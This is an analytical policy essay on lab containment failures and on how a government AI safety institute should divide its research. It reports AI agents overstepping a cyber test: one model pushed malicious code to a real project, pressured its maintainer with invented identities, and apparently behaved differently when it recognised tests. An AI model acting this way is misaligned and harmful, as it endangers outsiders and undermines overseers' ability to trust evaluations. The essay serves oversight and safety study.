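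For several years the institute, Merial and the environment ministry, Defra, had discussed replacing the pipes, but nobody had provided the money. Meanwhile the government had agreed to fund new laboratories on the site for £121 million. Merial's site director knew live virus was probably going down the pipe, but the institute's safety officer apparently did not.

Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories and was also the institute's biggest customer. It accounted for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright according to Spratt, and for 43% of the budget given by Anderson (2008) in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*. On either figure, Defra would have had to pay for much of any improvement its own inspector demanded. The inspector told Anderson that he had known live virus was probably reaching the drains, but had trusted the final treatment to kill it. Defra had accepted this danger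 as a "tacit risk" without ever formally assessing it. Its inspectors usually visited once a year and did not test any of the equipment.

The disease reached eight farms, and the authorities slaughtered 2,160 animals. The Health and Safety Executive then took over inspections. In November, 13 days after Merial got its licence back, a faulty valve released virus into the drains again. Outside pressure had got the drains repaired within three months, and this time they contained the virus. But that pressure had not yet got Merial and the neighbouring institute to communicate. Anderson found that Merial had not told the institute it was making vaccine again.

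Pirbright is weaker evidence against government laboratories than it seems, because the more likely source was a private company. Universities have had accidents too. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* mentions Britain's last fatal case of smallpox, in 1978, which followed an escape of the virus from a laboratory in Birmingham. The laboratory belonged to the University of Birmingham's medical school.

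The CDC's anthrax accident of June 2014 is a clearer case of a public laboratory making its own mistake. Staff in a high-security laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals and sent the samples to colleagues in less secure ones, without confirming that the treatment had killed them all. Dozens of people might have inhaled live spores, though nobody fell ill. The agriculture department was already inspecting the CDC's laboratories so that the agency would not inspect itself, but this did not prevent the accident. The CDC published its findings within a month. It also disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a dangerous bird flu virus, and that staff had taken about six weeks to tell the agency's leaders.

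### A Comet in a water tank

Public laboratories have also investigated other people's failures. One of the best examples is the Comet, the first jet airliner, built by the British company de Havilland. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the regulator considered every cause it could think of, decided that fire was the most likely, and had the fleet modified. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

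The government then told its aircraft laboratory at Farnborough to investigate with all its resources. The director, Arnold Hall, wanted to know whether the cabin suffered from fatigue, in which metal cracks under a repeated load that it could easily bear once. Air pressure inside the cabin stretches its skin slightly on every flight.

Engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. If they had used air, a burst would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin could split without blowing apart. This one had already made 1,230 flights, and it failed at the corner of a window after 1,830 more in the tank, a total of

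1,230 + 1,830 = 3,060

The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Part of the difference between the tank result and these figures came from the test, which left out vibration from the engines and the airflow. One of Farnborough's engineers estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service. Nominally identical parts can also last for very different lengths of time.

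De Havilland had tested a cabin section for fatigue in 1953, and it had survived 16,000 cycles. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why that result was misleading. De Havilland had already used the same section for a strength test at twice the normal pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. None of the aircraft that carried passengers had undergone that strength test. De Havilland had tested more thoroughly than the rules required, but nobody had noticed this difference.

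Besides using the tank, Farnborough's staff dropped wooden models to work out how the wreckage had fallen. Searchers used the results to choose a new area of seabed, where they found a piece of the cabin roof with clear signs of fatigue.

At the public inquiry that autumn, de Havilland at first sharply disputed Farnborough's interpretation of the tests, but by the end the two had no substantial disagreement. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955) reprints Farnborough's technical report, so any manufacturer could learn from it. In 1956 Britain began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. The Comet did not carry airline passengers again until 1958, when Boeing's 707 was also entering service. De Havilland cooperated fully, but a company in its position has little commercial reason to give its rivals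 such a detailed account of its mistake.

### AISI's accident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks. It told AI agents to find a protected piece of data in one of them and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Separate actions |
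|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance rather than a technical barrier had prevented it.

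Mythos 5 went outside the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Some later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent and these rates are less informative. There might have been fewer than nine cases if AISI had cleaned up after each one.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists the conditions that made this possible. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no system for monitoring runs live. These conditions do not fully explain what the agents did, since some went outside the test even when their instructions were correct.

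AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough. Defra had treated the drains at Pirbright in much the same way. People in both places knew about the weakness, but nobody was required to reassess it when the work became more dangerous.

The agents' actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its report on 4 August.

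### The replays

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses. AISI (2026) had replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 might not have believed AISI, but the result makes it harder to argue that the model had simply mistaken real people for part of a game.

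Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The replays cannot show which explanation is right. Farnborough's engineers could estimate how much gentler their tank was than real flight, but nobody can make a similar estimate of how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

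Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" rather than blaming it entirely on AISI's settings (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

AISI has changed how it runs these tests. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and staff now have to justify it each time. In August AISI said it was adding finer controls on what an agent can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It had also searched about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

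With that many tests, even a small risk in each one adds up. If one run in 10,000 harmed somebody outside, 40,000 runs would cause about four accidents. To keep the chance of any accident below 5%, the risk per run would have to be no more than about

0.05 / 40,000 = 1 in 800,000

Replays cannot show that a model is this reliable. A model that behaved perfectly 1,000 times in a row could still misbehave as often as once in about 330 runs. The containment therefore has to work even when the model misbehaves, and AISI now says the same.

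### Whether the state should run such tests

The case against AISI is that it created the danger it was supposed to study. It exposed people to an attack without their knowledge, using a version of the model unavailable to ordinary customers. According to The Record, this and similar accidents have raised questions about who is liable. Those questions are more awkward when the responsible body is part of the government that would have to answer them.

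Moving the tests to private companies would not clearly make them safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests built by an outside company. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them to it by mistake. One accident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August, while AISI found its own accident within about three days. The problem is therefore not limited to government, though these accidents are too few to show who is more careful in general.

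Stopping the tests would also be risky, because the first sign of this behaviour might then come from a customer's system, where nobody was keeping a full record. But AISI could have learned that Mythos 5 would attack outsiders without using the open internet, by building imitation websites and software projects and watching whether the model attacked those. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. An imitation may be less convincing, or may lack tools that a real attacker would download, so the results would sometimes understate what a model can do, but that is usually better than experimenting on strangers.

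Supporters of government testing can point out that AISI afterwards named the models, admitted its own mistakes and gave other testers enough information to check their systems. The replays also resemble the Comet test, since both reproduced a known failure where it could not hurt anyone. But Farnborough was more independent, because it was investigating somebody else's aircraft while AISI was investigating itself. In its report, AISI described itself as having "strong safety practices" shortly before conceding that nobody had been actively monitoring the test.

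On balance, the accident justifies changing how AISI runs dangerous tests, but not taking the tests away from it. AISI can test models from several rival developers under the same conditions. A government that gave up this work would have to rely on developers' own accounts of how their models behave without safeguards.

### Inspection, responsibility and publication

The older accidents suggest that somebody other than the operator should check the containment. The Health and Safety Executive later prosecuted the Pirbright Institute for breaking the terms of its licence, and a court fined it £22,000. The institute had reported the breaches itself, and no virus had escaped. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its accident. This is sensible, but METR cannot order AISI to stop a test, and a review after an accident does not replace regular inspection.

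An inspector should also test the containment, which Defra's inspectors did not do. For an AI test, the inspector could run a harmless program that tries to contact a dummy address outside the network, then check whether the system blocks it and how soon anyone notices. The Health and Safety Executive has the independence and legal experience to do this for AISI, but it would have to borrow computer security specialists. Even good inspectors will miss things, as the CDC's accident showed, so an institute also needs people watching the tests.

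Responsibility has to be clear before the test begins. A cyber test may involve a developer that switches off the safeguards, an institute that writes the task and a contractor that builds the network, and each could assume that another has checked the connection to the internet. One named person should have the authority to stop the test and the money to fix any faults in it. At Pirbright, the pipe was not replaced even though the rent, the licence and the research contracts were all in order. The agreement between the institute and the developer should also state who compensates outsiders if the test harms them.

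AISI published the main facts a week after it discovered the accident, and its analysis of the model's behaviour 11 weeks later. Publishing the facts first was a good choice because other testers could close the same gap without waiting for the analysis. Spratt and the Health and Safety Executive took about five weeks to report on Pirbright, and the Comet inquiry reported almost ten months after the Naples crash.

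Public reporting is also more reliable when outsiders will see the underlying records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts before it announced its first three accidents, but missed a fourth, which its staff found only when they were gathering transcripts to give to METR.

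## Which AI safety research fits a government institute

AISI has too few technical staff to do everything people want it to do, so its directors need a way to decide which research to do in-house, which to fund and which to leave to others.

### Two published procedures

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine American oversight regimes to see when governments do the checking themselves. Public bodies were most involved where a failure could do great harm, where the risk was uncertain, where auditors needed access to secret information, and where a company's claims were expensive to verify.

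The resulting procedure has three steps. A government first asks how much harm the technology could do and how uncertain that risk is. It then asks whether the auditor would see information that could hurt the public if it leaked, and finally how hard it is to check what the company says. The case for a public auditor grows with the potential harm, the uncertainty, the sensitivity of the information and the difficulty of checking.

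Cybersecurity at American nuclear power stations scores high at every step. An attacker who disabled a reactor's safety systems could endanger a whole region. A list of one station's weaknesses would help attackers. An inspector has to examine the equipment to verify the operator's account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its own inspectors for this work, while private accountants audit the finances of the companies that own the stations.

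Stein and colleagues think public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those where testers can see some or all of a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine how a company is managed, handle most security audits and run standard benchmarks.

The comparison covers how governments have divided the work but does not measure which division prevented more accidents. At Pirbright, public employees from Defra inspected a site that handled a dangerous virus, much as the procedure recommends, and the virus still escaped.

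*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who should build a test, though it notes that building and running one can be hard to separate. The developer can be government staff, government working with a contractor, an outside group with a grant, or the AI company. The paper applies nine criteria in two steps to find developers who are both capable of the job and suitable for it.

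The organization most capable of testing an AI model may not be the most suitable one to do it. An AI company usually has the skill and information to build a good test of its own model, but it has a stake in the result. A university has less of a stake, but may not have anyone cleared to write questions about pathogens. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that governments help a market of evaluators grow by providing public tools, accrediting evaluators and introducing them to AI companies.

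### Five questions from the record

Both procedures are about tests and audits, so they give little help with research that ends in a theorem or a new safeguard. Combined with the history of the older laboratories, they suggest five questions to ask about any line of research:

- Does the work need state secrets? NNSA's weapons experts could tell Anthropic which nuclear questions were worrying because they knew how weapons are made.
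- Does it need someone with nothing to sell? BRE's fire tests went wrong partly because the manufacturers were its customers.
- Does it gain value the longer it continues? Google DeepMind could train GraphCast because a public centre had assembled decades of weather records.
- Do several countries have to accept the result? Japan accepts German calibration certificates because the two countries' laboratories compare their measurements.
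- Would anyone else do it well? American manufacturers improved their piston engines without being told to, but did not develop a jet.

The most important question is who else would do the work, because AISI's staff are scarce. When nobody else would, the institute should use its own staff if the work needs secret information or independence, and pay outside mathematicians if any good mathematician could do it. The answer depends on how good the alternatives are, which changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

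### What METR could see

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has gone further than any other outside group in reviewing a leading developer's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight claims to argue that the danger from misaligned models was low. Anthropic argued that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it existed. One limitation the report listed was that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

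In October three METR researchers published a review of this argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

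The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but had no records of their own to check that evidence against. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

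Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have better access than before, much like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

On 5 November METR published two more assessments, based on extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help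 other developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

So METR saw far more in November than in October, but its readers could check less of it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another non-profit, uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for when an assessor reads private evidence and gives the public only a conclusion. This arrangement is reasonable if readers trust the assessor. METR has earned some trust by publicly disagreeing with Anthropic more than once. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

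A government institute could improve on this arrangement by sending the full evidence to ministers, who do not compete with AI developers. The weapons laboratories do the same with their yearly letters. If Parliament gave it the power, an institute could also demand the same access from every developer, whereas METR can review only the companies that invite it. But given METR's record, an institute does not need to review every company's risk report itself.

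### Auditors by 31 December

In a September accord with President Trump, six American companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and send the results to a committee of its own board. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

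The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company now has until 31 December to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the companies have to finish the standards. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

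The quality of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. No one was doing better than this in January 2026. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. METR's work at Anthropic has probably moved beyond the lowest level, but we can infer little from this about what the other five companies will allow.

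Companies also have a lot of influence over their auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, and that auditors lack shared standards.

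Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. That is a good rule, but it doesn't cover every conflict of interest. Accenture, one of the firms Anthropic has chosen, earns much of its income by helping businesses adopt new technology, including AI, so a harsh report could be awkward for the rest of its business.

Financial auditors can also be lenient with the companies that hire and pay them. Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts for Enron, an energy company that was one of its most valuable clients. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on that board's experience to recommend a similar body for AI. It also suggests that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay the fees, so that companies cannot pick a lenient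 one.

An institute could check the auditors by repeating some of their work. If it repeats a random share f of an auditor's tests, and the auditor has softened k of the results, the chance of repeating at least one softened test is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If an auditor softens five results, an institute that repeats a random fifth of the tests has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of repeating at least one of the five, and repeating 45% raises the chance to about 95%. The institute would still have to notice the difference, which is hard when honestly reported results vary as much as they did in the joint tests of 2024. But an auditor who knows that the institute may repeat any test has a good reason to report them all accurately.

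### Help with weapons and attacks

Evaluating whether a model can help someone build a weapon is the research that best fits a government's own staff, because it requires classified knowledge and independence from the developer. Shlegeris notes that in a review like METR's of Anthropic, most of the secrets belong to the company, while in tests of dangerous abilities like AISI's, most belong to the tester. AISI keeps the full details of its methods private for this reason, according to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary of its agenda (*UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published*).

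The most informative tests measure human uplift, or how much more people can do with a model than without it, but few organizations besides a government institute seem likely to run them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on AI evaluation and found this method only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in AISI's own approach.

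Uplift tests are expensive because they need people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

participants. A rise from 20% to 54%, roughly the effect that AISI found with virus recovery plans, needs only 28 people in each group. A rise from 20% to 30% needs about 290. That smaller effect could still matter a great deal if many people had access to the model, and a company has little reason to pay for a trial that size to find out.

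Outside organizations can do part of AISI's unclassified work. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, already evaluates models for Anthropic, for example. AISI's specialists should concentrate on work that requires a security clearance.

### How to measure

There is a strong case for publicly funding the science of evaluation, because every tester can use the results for free. The methods also have to work in different countries, and they improve as data accumulates over years.

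Research on measurement may also have to come before auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran such a test correctly and still learn very little about the danger.

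This is a strong reason not to trust the first audits too much, but only a weak reason to postpone them. TREC's assessors started judging search results before they knew how much their judgements varied, and they found out by doing the work. Auditors can also check simpler things now, such as whether a company's monitoring was switched on.

The national institutes still have much to work out about evaluation methods. The guidance NAAIMES (2026) published in July does not explain how to build a new evaluation. UK AISI reports that members of the network agree that evaluators should test whole systems, including the software around a model, but have not agreed on how to do it. They have also not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be. AISI's own staff should do this work because they see more unreleased models than most academics do, and grants could bring in statisticians and psychologists.

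### A record of capabilities

METR and Epoch AI already publish good long-run trends, so AISI should not duplicate them. It can instead test closed models from several developers with the safeguards switched off, and keep the transcripts.

A small permanent team could do this work, since the evaluation staff have to build the tests anyway. The team should also make scored forecasts. Outsiders could make them too, and AISI might learn from comparing the results.

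### Investigating incidents

After finding a fourth incident in which Claude got into real computer systems during a test, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No government institute could have done this, because it would have lacked the transcripts and probably the computing power. It would also struggle to check the result by sampling. If investigators read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 472,000 missed incidents.

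The institute would do better to measure what share of incidents the company's search finds. It could hide a few hundred artificial incidents, some of them well disguised, among the real transcripts and count how many the company's software detects. It could also compare incidents at different companies, which no single developer can do, and publish the causes so that others can avoid them, as Farnborough did with the Comet crashes.

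Incident investigation therefore fits a government institute very well in principle. But until Parliament creates a duty to report incidents, a team of four or five people, with an agreement to borrow testers in an emergency, would probably be enough. The team should not investigate AISI's own accidents. METR or the Health and Safety Executive could do that.

### Attacking the developers' safeguards

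Many people can test a safeguard. Companies pay outside specialists to attack their models, and academics do it for publications. Safeguards also change often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Somebody therefore has to repeat the tests continually, and a market can supply this routine work better than a government department.

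AISI should keep the tests that need secret knowledge, mainly tests of safeguards against biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. It should also occasionally run the same attacks on several companies' models, because an auditor hired by one company can't tell whether a rival's product is safer. Private auditors can do most of the rest, once someone has checked that they are competent.

### Alignment theory and interpretability

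Theoretical work on alignment requires no secret information and very little access to companies' models. It takes time, and the researchers it needs would rather stay at a university. AISI's alignment team already tries to frame its problems so that these researchers can work on them (UK AISI). The state should mostly fund outside researchers to solve these problems, as it did through the Alignment Project, and employ enough theorists of its own to recognise a good proposal.

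Private grants as large as Resolution's have weakened the argument that only governments will fund this research. But private funding depends on a few donors, so public grants are still useful, particularly if they last for five or ten years. A mathematician has little reason to change subject for a fund that closes after one round.

Interpretability is a weaker candidate for in-house research. Developers have the best access to their own models and a commercial reason to understand why they fail. Universities can experiment on open-weight models. An institute that built a large team would compete with both for the same researchers.

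But AISI needs a few staff who can use these methods. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its answers alone may not reveal this, but evidence from inside the model might. A developer could also claim that its interpretability tools show that a model is honest, and ministers would need someone who could judge that claim.

AISI could test such claims with a contest, as NIST did with ciphers. One team would train an open model to misbehave in particular circumstances, and other teams would try to find the hidden behaviour, some with access to the model's internals and some without. The difference in their success rates would show how much access to the internals helps. A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so good results would be only partly reassuring.

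### Effects on society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates tests of what a model can do, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. Third parties, including governments, are often best placed to study the social effects, partly because governments may have access to public data that companies do not, such as tax records that show whether a model's users still have jobs.

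That argument supports having the state do this research, but not necessarily AISI. Statistical offices already run large surveys and have rules to stop ministers interfering with the results. That protection matters because findings on jobs, elections or children are politically awkward. Ministers have already told AISI not to work on bias or freedom of speech, and they would be at least as tempted to suppress a study of AI and unemployment.

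AISI should keep the experiments that need unreleased models or its own technical skill, such as its study of persuasion. It could leave the rest to universities and statistical offices, while advising them and helping them obtain usage data from developers. Hospitals, banks and other businesses should test AI where they use it, but they rarely get the information they need from developers, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. AISI could help them get it.

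| Line of research | State secrets | Independence | Long record | Several countries | Would others do it well? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse evaluations | yes | yes | useful | close allies | unclassified part only | own staff |
| Science of evaluation | rarely | useful | yes | yes | too little of it | own staff, plus grants |
| Tracking capabilities | sometimes | yes | yes | yes | partly | small permanent team |
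| Incident investigation | sometimes | yes | yes | yes | mostly within one company | own staff, growing once reports are compulsory |
| Testing safeguards | for weapons | yes | useful | useful | mostly | own staff for the worst risks, auditors for the rest |
| Alignment theory | no | useful | useful | no | depends on a few donors | grants, plus a few theorists |
| Interpretability | no | to check claims | no | no | mostly | small team to use and check it |
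| Social effects | no | yes | yes | useful | largely | commission from others |

### Where the four models disagree

People who want an AI safety institute to resemble a measurement laboratory, a security laboratory, a forecasting service or a health agency should all be able to agree that it should work on the science of evaluation and keep a record. A weapons expert and a forecaster both need to know whether this year's model scored higher than last year's because it is more capable or because the test was easier.

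Measurement and security laboratories differ most on secrecy, since a measurement laboratory would publish much that a security laboratory would withhold. An institute that does both kinds of work can manage this conflict more easily with separate teams, so that the classified team's habits don't spread to tests that are safe to publish.

Supporters of the health agency model and the measurement laboratory model also disagree about investigating incidents. A health agency could hardly function without incident reports, but supporters of a measurement laboratory may worry that companies will stop cooperating with testers who also investigate them. De Havilland's cooperation with Farnborough gives some reason to think this fear is exaggerated, although the company had little choice after two crashes.

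An institute following the security model would prefer to build safeguards with companies, as NNSA did, while a measurement laboratory would prefer not to help design anything it has to test. Both positions are sensible, and AISI can follow both if the people who advise companies on safeguards don't also test them.

None of the four models is much of a precedent for work on alignment theory. A standards laboratory wants something to measure, a weather service wants observations, and a health agency wants cases. The weapons laboratories do basic science, but mostly in support of a particular weapon or task. The better precedents, NACA's research and government grants to universities, fall outside the four models, so someone who reasons only from those models would probably cut alignment theory first.

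### If access became a right, or auditing matured

A legal right to test models, combined with a duty to report incidents, would do most to strengthen the case for incident investigation, which could become one of AISI's largest activities. The right would also let AISI test safeguards without warning and name the products that failed. Interpretability would become somewhat more attractive, because AISI's team could examine the internals of frontier models and not only open ones. The case for working on alignment theory and the science of evaluation would hardly change, since neither depends much on what a company allows.

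Most countries do not seem close to granting such a right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some of those 30 let the company choose between the two.

Better private auditing would mainly affect safeguards and routine tests. AISI could give up most of its unclassified testing and repeat a sample of the auditors' work instead. Someone would also have to accredit auditors and remove bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want a separate non-profit to do this, with government approval of its standards. That seems better than giving the job to AISI, because AISI would be judging auditors it also needs as partners.

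Ministers should wait to make this change until the auditors hired in December 2026 have published some findings that their clients disliked and kept their contracts afterwards. AISI would also have to keep testing a few models from start to finish, even when auditors could do it more cheaply, so that its staff could still recognise a bad audit. Ministers had nobody who could tell whether BRE's fire safety advice was sound.
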